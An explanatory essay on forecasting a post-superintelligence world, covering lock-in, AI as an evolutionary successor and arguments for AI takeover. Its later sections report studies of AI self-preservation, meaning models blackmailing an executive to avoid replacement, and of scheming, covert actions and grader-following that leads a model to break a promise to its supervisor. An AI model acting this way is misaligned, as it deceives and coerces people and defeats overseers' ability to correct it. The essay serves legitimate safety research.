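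The expansion of the universe limits how far they could go. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts the maximum at galaxies now about 16.6 billion light years away, which only light could reach. A frontier that advances at a fraction v of the speed of light can reach galaxies 16.6 × v billion light years away, but a new colony can signal home only if it lies within 16.6 × v/(1 + v). His formulas give these results for the three probe speeds, if the frontier kept up with the probes:

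| Speed of the frontier | Final radius (billion light years) | Furthest colony that can signal home (billion light years) | Share of the volume that never can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 8.3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| 80% | 13.3 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 99% | 16.4 | 8.3 | 87% |

Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would keep expanding, because it could use distant matter to compute better plans or build stronger defences. Olson points out that colonies beyond signalling distance could never send anything back, so such a mind would have no reason to found them. But if each colony had its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, the expansion would continue to the physical limit. Physics therefore sets the maximum size of the colonised region, and the actual size depends on what the colonisers want.

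The only observations that bear on the forecast come from astronomy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, yet nobody has seen a sign of any. Vinge suggested that they might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom rejected this. The lack of any sign is strong evidence that civilisations like ours don't usually expand in this way if they are common, but it is no evidence about Bostrom's forecast if they are extremely rare.

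### Goals that almost any mind would share

Predicting what a superintelligence would do, and not just what it could do, requires knowing something about its goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems, whatever their purpose, would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this idea into two theses.

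The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A mind could be extremely intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who plans carefully for his future but doesn't care how much pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. This preference may be irrational, but it need not make him worse at planning.

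The thesis allows for a few exceptions, since a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. It is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't cover which goals people are likely to build into a machine, or whether they could build in the ones they chose. On its own, it makes prediction harder, because we can't infer a mind's goals from its intelligence.

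Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many different final goals call for the same means. This restores some predictability. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. It will calculate fewer if somebody switches it off or gives it another goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It will calculate more if it becomes more intelligent, improves its technology or acquires more matter and energy for computers. A machine whose goal was to count grains of sand would have much the same reasons. Even a machine whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources so that it could keep recounting the paperclips, if doing so didn't set back any of its goals.

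Bostrom lists exceptions here too. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable advisers might have little use for more intelligence. An agent might also stop needing some of the intelligence it has, as the sea squirt larva does when it attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom also admits that nobody fully understands how these reasons would work between several powerful minds. Even where they do apply, we can't predict from them how a superintelligence would act, just as nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves from its goal.

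The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since tested the thesis more formally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would be more likely to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. He finds no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

A simple case shows how the tendency to keep choices open arises. An agent must pick one of two doors, the first leading to a single outcome and the second to a choice of three. If the agent ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite has a three in four chance of being behind the second door, so it will usually, but not always, choose that door. Designers won't pick goals at random, so the result may not carry over to the machines they build.

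Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts that it helps much with prediction. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom's strongest cases also involve a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

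Bostrom suggested in 1998 that ordinary economic reasoning might predict some of what minds would do in a world where many of them competed. Hanson later tried this at book length in *The Age of Em*. Finney (1998) thought that Hanson's reasoning from natural selection might also predict some of their behavior.

### The track hypothesis

Instrumental convergence predicts the means a superintelligence would use, but what it did with the world would depend on its final goals. In 1998 Bostrom argued that people could predict these too, because the first superintelligence would get its goals from whoever made it. He thought the most influential people at that time were likely to hold only a fairly small number of different values. For each value, some arrangement of matter would contain as much as possible of what that value favours, and a superintelligence without rivals would gradually bring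 that arrangement about. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because once events were on one of these courses, they would continue to its end.

The hypothesis requires the superintelligence to keep its original goal. Bostrom argues in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would. If you want X, and you know that becoming someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you have a reason not to change. He compares the superintelligence to a friend who cares about you and so wants to keep caring about you. Bostrom concedes that the argument may not apply to humans, who have many competing desires and perhaps no top goal. It applies to a machine only if the machine has a clearly defined top goal.

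The builders must also succeed in giving the machine the goal they intended. Bostrom acknowledged in 1998 that they might make a serious mistake. The world could then still follow a set course, but nobody could predict it from what the builders wanted. The risk is lower if engineers make the superintelligence from a whole brain emulation, a detailed copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer. The superintelligence might inherit that person's values, though Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

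### Why the far future might become easier to predict

The track hypothesis is about a single mind with a single goal, but Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach a similar conclusion about institutions in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AI able to do everything a person can do would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They call this lock-in. By their definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was in real doubt before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

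Their argument starts from how reliably digital information can be stored. If each copy of a file has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error at a given place, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. With enough copies in different places, an institution could preserve a written constitution and also minds that understood what its founders meant by it. In a difficult case, it could start up fresh copies of those minds and ask them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, compares this to the Supreme Court being able to call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

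Learning might still change the values of the minds that did the institution's daily work. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often and having unchanged copies supervise them. The institution could also present the same case to many copies, varying the order of the arguments, to see whether they agreed. As a last resort, it could forbid research in philosophy or stop technological progress.

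They argue that if such an institution began with overwhelming military and economic power, only an alien civilisation or the end of usable resources would be likely to stop it. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are less sure that people can give an AI the right values. They expect AI systems with the wrong values to end up in charge if people fail at that, so ordinary human history would not simply resume.

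They argue mainly that lock-in would be possible, and say much less about whether anyone would choose it. But they note that even a small constant chance of it would add up over time. If the world had a one in a thousand chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, the chance of it doing so would be 63 per cent within a thousand years and 99 per cent within five thousand.

MacAskill also thinks rulers could reach lock-in step by step. A government that was secure for ten years could use the time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one pocket. History keeps changing because leaders die, new generations hold new values, inventions upset the balance of power, and countries conquer one another. Advanced technology could put an end to each of these.

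The far future might therefore be easier to predict after the Singularity than before it, even if people could not predict as far ahead during the transition. Nobody in 1900 could have known who would govern Russia in 1950, but people living under a locked-in constitution might know what the law would be in ten thousand years. Popper's argument against predicting history depends on the growth of knowledge, so it would also weaken if a civilisation eventually discovered nearly everything there is to discover.

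Lock-in would be much less help to people trying to predict the future before the transition. They would be like a roulette gambler who knows that the ball will settle in one of the pockets but not which one. Lock-in would also fix only some features of the world. A constitution could stay the same for a million years while art, friendship and daily life kept changing unpredictably.

Hanson disputes the idea of value lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He writes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software never dies, but it decays as people modify it and the systems around it change. He thinks a single power could impose its values everywhere only after a very sudden intelligence explosion, which he considers unlikely. He expects any power that ruled the Earth to meet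 alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

His examples are weaker than they look, because mortal people run firms and nations, and programmers usually change software on purpose. An institution made of copied minds might not share those causes of change. But Finnveden and colleagues have no example of a mind that kept its values over a very long time while still learning. Their case for lock-in is therefore much stronger for storing values than for acting on them faithfully.

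### Knowing what happens without knowing what it is like

Even a correct prediction might leave out what people most want to know, such as how the pleasure in Bostrom's pleasure-filled universe would feel. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul studied choices in which ordinary people face the same difficulty.

Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. Another is an imaginary offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love their new lives and would never go back, but becoming vampires may have changed what they care about. You can't imagine what being a vampire is like, and you don't know whether to judge the offer by your current preferences or by the ones you would acquire. You can't follow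 the usual advice to compare how good each outcome would be for you, because you can't say how good life as a vampire would be.

People deciding whether to have children can look at how similar people fared, but the first person to become posthuman would have no such examples. Later people could ask posthumans, but the answers would be hard to interpret. MacAskill points out that a future ruler might design citizens who approved of the regime. An observer could then predict with near certainty that the citizens would say they were happy, but would learn almost nothing about whether their world was good to live in.

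Bostrom warned of a false utopia, a world that we would now call desirable but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. People planning for the future could foresee every physical fact about such a world and still choose it by mistake.

The table applies these methods to particular questions, on the assumption that superintelligence exists:

| Question about the world afterwards | Can people predict it now? | Reason |
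|---|---|---|
| Will anyone signal faster than light? | Yes: no | Relativity forbids it, unless that part of physics is wrong |
| How fast will computers be? | Partly | Physics suggests a maximum, but perhaps nobody will come near it |
| Will a superintelligence seek resources and protect its goals? | Partly | Both help with many goals, but not with all of them or in every situation |
| Will it spread through space? | Partly | Known physics allows it, but how far it goes depends on its goals |
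| What will it want in the end? | Partly | Its builders' values are a guide only if they succeed in building them in |
| How will it get what it wants? | No | People would have to plan as well as it does |
| What will it discover? | No, apart from limits already proved | Anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it |
| Will its values last for millions of years? | Partly | Copies can preserve them, but learning or rivals might change them |
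| Which values will be locked in, if any are? | No, beyond a list of candidates | The outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet |
| What will it be like to be posthuman? | No | People may have to become posthuman to find out |

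## Whether this would be a new stage of evolution

Some people have also used the history of life to predict that, after a Singularity, machine minds would be the next stage of evolution and would succeed humans as the leading species. Biologists can check whether AI resembles earlier evolutionary changes. Even if it does, humans would not necessarily lose that position.

### The idea of a successor species

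In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler wrote *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist, asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, and answered that people were already building it. He traced all machinery back to the lever and treated machines as a new kingdom of nature that had developed far faster than plants or animals. He described watches as the small descendants of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and thought they might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that usefulness to people played the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things.

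The letter is partly comic, but its argument is careful. Butler expected humans to survive as something like the machines' horses and dogs. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and make new ones. He first wrote that people would always be the ones to make new machines, then allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since people wanted them to. In his account, human safety depends on machines needing people to reproduce. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people could no longer do this, their servitude had already begun.

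In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec proposed a mechanism borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals. A growing crystal can repeat the irregularities in its layers, and when it breaks, each piece can continue the pattern, so clay might have a simple kind of heredity. Cairns-Smith supposed that some crystals spread better because they helped to form useful organic molecules, and that eventually the molecules could copy themselves and life no longer needed the clay. He called this a genetic takeover, meaning that one material replaces another as the carrier of heredity.

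Moravec thought human genes were now in the clay's position. Genes build brains, and brains produce culture, which people pass on by teaching. Culture still needs human bodies, but machines that could maintain and redesign themselves would remove that need. Cairns-Smith's account of the origin of life is speculative, so the precedent may never have happened. Moravec's forecast could still come true, provided machines can do everything people now do for them, including mining, making chips and repairing power lines.

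Some later versions of the idea don't involve replacing humans. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* lists them as physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the conquest of the whole universe. Because of the merger, humans are part of what comes next.

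In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark sorted life by what it can redesign. Bacteria, his Life 1.0, change their bodies and behaviour mostly by evolving. Humans, his Life 2.0, can learn new languages and skills but are largely stuck with the bodies they inherit. Life 3.0 could redesign both its body and its behaviour. A person who could rebuild their own body and brain at will would count as Life 3.0, as would a machine with the same ability.

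### What biologists count as a major transition

Biologists define a new stage more exactly. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified a small number of major transitions in evolution, including the origins of chromosomes, complex cells, many-celled organisms and human language. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) quotes their criteria. A major transition changes how "information is stored and transmitted". It also tends to bring together entities that used to reproduce independently, so that they "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit". Szathmáry kept both ideas when he revised the theory in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015).

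The origin of complex cells meets both criteria. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply our cells with usable energy. They have lost most of their genes and can no longer reproduce outside a cell.

AI arguably meets the criterion about information. People have to learn French or surgery from scratch even if their parents knew it well, whereas a company can make an exact copy of everything a trained AI model has learned by copying a file. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, points out that AI systems could also inherit traits their predecessors acquired through use, and improve by design rather than through chance mutations. But writing and printing also changed how people store and pass on information, and neither is on the 1995 list.

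*Cognition spaces* (2026) proposes that the transition may instead be in the evolution of memes, the ideas and habits that spread from person to person. For most of history, memes could exist only in human minds and institutions, which limited them to what people could understand and cared about. Language models might loosen that limit.

AI does not yet meet the reproduction criterion. People have children without AI, and AI systems have never been able to reproduce without people, so they have not lost any independence.

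Szathmáry now thinks a further transition is possible. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that current trends might soon produce AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could evolve. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly four billion years.

### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued that people and AI could come to reproduce together surprisingly easily. If something outside two partners forces them to reproduce as a pair, natural selection can act on the pairs, even if the partners are not well suited at the start. The partners may then adapt until they no longer need the outside arrangement.

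An experiment in his laboratory showed the starting point. Researchers put red and green bacteria, identical except for their colour markers, into 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half of the wells and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the green cells, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells with the most even mixture, both colours survived because selection among communities had overcome the green cells' advantage.

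Rainey imagined a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and every child to receive a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. If some combinations of person and device left more descendants than others, natural selection would act on the combination. He pointed out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information on them. He also worried that a government or religious group might tamper with what was passed on.

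This route would be very slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations take about a thousand years, and software goes out of date in a few years or less. Children would also get new AI from companies, not just from their parents. Rainey says that gut microbes and their human host would evolve as one unit if babies got the microbes only from their mothers and never exchanged them later. Unless people inherited AI almost as strictly, selection on human-AI pairs would be weak.

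Companies might provide a faster route. Rainey (2026) observes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that businesses differ and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new firm, which would recruit its own people and resemble its parent. Competition could then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects that such firms would tend to select and keep workers who complied with the AI's decisions.

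A person and an AI that evolved as a unit might still not think as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes five levels of integration between them. AI that helps someone organise information is common today. At the deepest level, which Shi classes as not established, the two would jointly maintain and revise memories of events and use them in many kinds of thinking.

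### Absorption or replacement

A major transition usually absorbs the older units and keeps them alive. Descendants of the bacteria that became mitochondria live in nearly every cell of our bodies, and other bacteria still live on their own. But the absorbed partner lost its independence. In the same 2026 paper, Rainey notes that the archaeal partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium came to supply its energy. He warns that the lineage that starts a transition may not end up in control, so humans could become the mitochondria of a system they had created.

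*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that absorbed units tend to become simpler over time. A simple part is easier to control, though an intelligent one may be more useful to the whole. If humans were absorbed, they would lose their dominance without dying out, and their situation could resemble the fate Vinge found most disturbing, in which human-like minds serve as components of larger systems.

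A genetic takeover would end differently, because the new carriers of heredity would no longer need the old ones. People might still survive, even though machines no longer needed them. The better comparison for AI therefore depends on whether machines will continue to need people, the question on which Butler wavered.

### Natural selection among AI systems

AI might also evolve without merging with humans. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which any population evolves by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems would meet them all:

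| Condition | Among lions | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Males differ in how they treat other males' cubs | Systems differ in goals, planning ability and the rules they follow |
| Heredity: later individuals resemble earlier ones | Cubs inherit genes | Developers copy, adapt or imitate earlier systems |
| Differences in reproduction: some kinds spread faster | Some males father more cubs | Customers adopt some systems and drop others |

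A population that meets the conditions can evolve, but not necessarily in a harmful direction. Hendrycks therefore also has to argue that competition would favour selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. The lions don't have to understand this for the behaviour to spread.

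An AI that will never break the law has fewer options than one whose only rule is not to get caught. An AI that is hard to switch off is more likely to remain in use. Hendrycks expects companies under pressure from rivals to choose the more effective systems and gradually stop checking their work.

An equation devised by the population geneticist George Price gives the strength of such an effect. If copies keep a trait unchanged, the trait's average value z̄ changes in each round by

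Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in one system, w is the number of copies that system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI systems are hard to switch off (z = 1) and leave 1.1 copies each, while the other half are easy to switch off (z = 0) and leave 1 copy each. The covariance is 0.025 and the average number of copies is 1.05, so the share of systems that are hard to switch off rises by 2.4 percentage points in one round. After 24 rounds, that share is about 91 per cent.

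This argument avoids one weakness of Bostrom's instrumental convergence, which requires a mind that reasons well about how to reach its goals. A system could spread because people find it hard to switch off, even if it has no goal that survival would serve. The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions. Hendrycks doubts that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do well among competitors without that obsession, and notes that seeking power can make an agent less likely to spread.

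AI systems might still help one another. Under a rule worked out by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping another individual when

r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the one helped, c is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely they are related. For human brothers and sisters r is one half. Identical copies of an AI model would have an r of 1, so helping would pay whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. Humans and AI share no genes, so the rule gives AI no reason to help us. But AI models do learn from human writing, and Moravec thought of intelligent machines as our children because they would inherit our culture.

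### Whether developers are breeders

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that AI evolves more like farm animals than like wild ones. Developers decide which systems to copy, and they can select for obedience and gentleness. The more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less it resembles the blind selection that led lions to kill cubs. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI if customers want a docile product. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that Darwin discussed the power of human breeders before he turned to natural selection.

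Suppose, in the calculation above, that developers test for resistance to being switched off and reject a fifth of the systems that have it. This more than cancels those systems' market advantage, because they now leave 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, copies each. Over 24 rounds, their share falls from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. A developer who rejects selfish systems may lose to one who doesn't, and by the time people notice a harmful trait they may depend too heavily on the system to withdraw it. Selection also acts on what the breeder can observe. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. With AI the problem could be worse, because developers who reward answers that look right may select systems that tell people what they want to hear. Unlike a dog, a capable AI might also work out which traits are being judged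 and behave well only when somebody is checking.

Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The danger is that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they argue that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select for traits that help AI escape it. If a million unauthorised copies existed and a security program removed all but the ten that could evade it, any new copies would come from those ten. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way.

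HUN-REN reports that the team therefore wants human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, have already given up that control, since anyone can then copy and alter the model. The model then has many breeders, some of them careless or malicious, but it isn't feral, because a person still has to decide to run each copy.

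Boudry and Friederich agree with Müller and colleagues that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry adds that humans have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox, after centuries of trying. But he disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how near the danger is. They think it could come before AI matches humans. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they suggest that AI complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity "may be a more critical milestone" than AGI.

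At present the domestication comparison fits the leading models better, because each new one needs a company's money, staff and permission. Hendrycks's argument is then mostly about whether competition would push these companies, as the breeders, to choose systems they would rather not have.

### What "dominant species" means

If dominance were a matter of numbers, AI might soon overtake humans. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. If that pace continued, a thousandfold rise would take

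ln 1000 / ln 4.6 ≈ 4.5 years

Suppose AI capacity in mid-2026 was enough to run 10 million agents at once. By about the start of 2031 it would be enough for 10 billion, more than the number of people. The human population grows by a little under 1 per cent a year, so it would take roughly 800 years to grow a thousandfold. Epoch AI expects AI capacity growth to slow, but even at 2.5 times a year, the thousandfold rise would take only about 7.5 years.

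But population size is a poor guide to who is in charge. The world has more than 20 billion chickens, well over twice as many as people, because people breed them. There could likewise be many AI agents because people find them useful. Agents are also harder to count than chickens, since the number of running copies of a program can fall from a thousand to zero within a day.

Weight is also a poor guide to which form of life is dominant, because it would rank plants first and livestock above humans. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, bacteria 70 billion, livestock 0.1 billion and humans 0.06 billion.

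In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that people tend to choose measures of success that humans do well on. He prefers to measure success by persistence, or how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species. Cyanobacteria have lasted for billions of years and put the oxygen into the atmosphere, a larger change than any humans have made so far. Klotz also suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. If so, a more intelligent successor might not last long either.

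Persistence is a good measure of success, but the debate about displacement is about control. Cyanobacteria changed the air but could not choose whether to do it. Humans can decide whether to drain a marsh or protect a species of crab, and the crabs cannot influence the decision. Measured by control, humans are dominant now, though they rarely act together, and the power to decide is spread very unevenly among governments, companies and individuals. AI could therefore gain control over one part of life, such as trade or weapons, before it had much influence over others.

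An AI could do this without belonging to a species. The best-known definition of a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another but not with outsiders. AI models don't breed, and developers can train one model on the answers of an unrelated one, so abilities pass between lines that share no ancestor. Bacteria don't fit that definition well either, and biologists group them by descent and genetic similarity, an approach that might also work for families of AI models.

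*The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) takes the phrase "digital species" from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman. The phrase can mislead by suggesting that all AI systems are on the same side. Two systems that serve rival companies may have less in common with each other than with their owners. Humans could also lose control to a single machine, which would hardly be a species.

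### Evolution without a ladder

Most life has not evolved towards greater intelligence, though talk of a "next stage" suggests that it has. Bacteria are still among the most abundant living things, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors. Klotz notes that mass extinctions have not favoured the more intelligent species. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained why the most complex organisms could become more complex even if evolution had no tendency towards complexity. Life began close to the simplest form possible, so random changes could go much further towards complexity than away from it.

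In the theory of major transitions, the transitions are changes in what counts as an individual, and most lineages never went through the later ones. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* stresses that they are not a list of steps on the way to human intelligence. A history of life focused on ants might end with the ant colony. Kurzweil's epochs lead to intelligent machines partly because he chose which events to include.

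Technology differs from natural evolution because people aim at particular improvements. AI has become more capable because companies set out to make it so, and they may continue until it surpasses humans. The lack of direction in biology is therefore no evidence that superintelligence won't arrive, but it does undermine the claim that the history of life makes its arrival inevitable.

Some people infer from evolution's supposed direction that its next step would be good. Hendrycks cites Tegmark's account that Google co-founder Larry Page considered digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Hendrycks replies that evolution is no guide to what is good, since it produced lions that kill cubs and humans who tend to distrust strangers. AI systems might fare no better under evolution. They could spend their existence in an endless contest for resources, though none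 of them would have chosen to compete.

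## How control could pass to AI by force or by consent

Control could pass from humans to AI whether or not AI counts as a species or a new stage of evolution. AI systems might seize control, which researchers call a takeover, or people might choose to hand it over. Almost everyone who predicts a takeover wants to prevent it, but some who predict a handover look forward to it.

### The argument for takeover

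The argument has four steps:

1. People build AI systems that are far more capable than all of humanity.
2. Those systems have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Whatever the goals are, the systems can usually achieve more by gaining power and stopping people from interfering.
4. The systems have the means to do this.

If all four steps are true, humans lose control of their future and may die out. The third step is Bostrom's instrumental convergence. The fourth resembles the forecast that Deep Blue would beat a weaker player.

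The second step is about alignment. An AI system is aligned with its developers if it tries to do what they intend, whether or not it succeeds. Alignment is separate from capability, so a highly capable system can still be misaligned. Alignment can fail because developers reward the wrong thing, or because the system learns something other than what they meant to teach. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe two systems that learned something unintended. One was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Another was supposed to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

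Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that engineers don't write a modern AI model's goals into its code. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured humans who left many descendants. Humans ended up wanting sweet food and sex, which used to help them leave descendants, but now they make calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI wants that are just as hard to foresee, and they think very few of those wants would be best satisfied by a world full of free and healthy people. A superintelligence might kill humans without hating them,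 because it had other uses for the Earth's matter and energy. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they call for an international ban.

One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that natural selection couldn't inspect its products or plan ahead, whereas developers can test a model thousands of times and change its training when they find a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that all these tests take place while the AI is too weak to take over, and that what matters is how it behaves later, when a failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Their reply is persuasive if the AI behaves well only because people are watching, but less so if it has learned to care about what people want. The dispute is largely about which kind of AI training tends to produce.

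The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a more moderate version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument into six claims about the period before 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming that the ones above it are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
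| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

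The overall probability is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10. Small disagreements about each claim can greatly change the final estimate. Doubling both of the 40 per cent figures, for example, would give about 21 per cent. Among other researchers who filled in their own numbers, Soares got more than 77 per cent and Thorstad about 0.00002 per cent.

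A takeover need not kill anyone, and people can lose control without one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if failures in automated systems disrupted the food supply. Control also comes in degrees. A country might no longer understand its financial markets but still decide for itself whether to go to war.

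### Evidence from current models

Researchers can't test the whole argument, since no existing AI is more capable than all of humanity. But they have tested whether current models pick up unintended goals and whether they resist interference.

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In one test, each model handled email for a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it reasoned that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it reasoned that it was being tested.

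A few months later, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, on "scheming", or pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. The two organisations found behaviour consistent with scheming in leading models from several companies. They also developed a training method that cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. But according to Højmark and colleagues, that training carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of what was grading it.

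Højmark and his colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this problem in July 2026. Companies now train models largely by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

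The researchers separated the grader's influence from that of OpenAI's leadership by changing what the model believed about each. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training rather than instructions because the model might have disbelieved instructions or suspected a test. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. The difference in how often the two copies broke the promise measures how much the model follows the grader.

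| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

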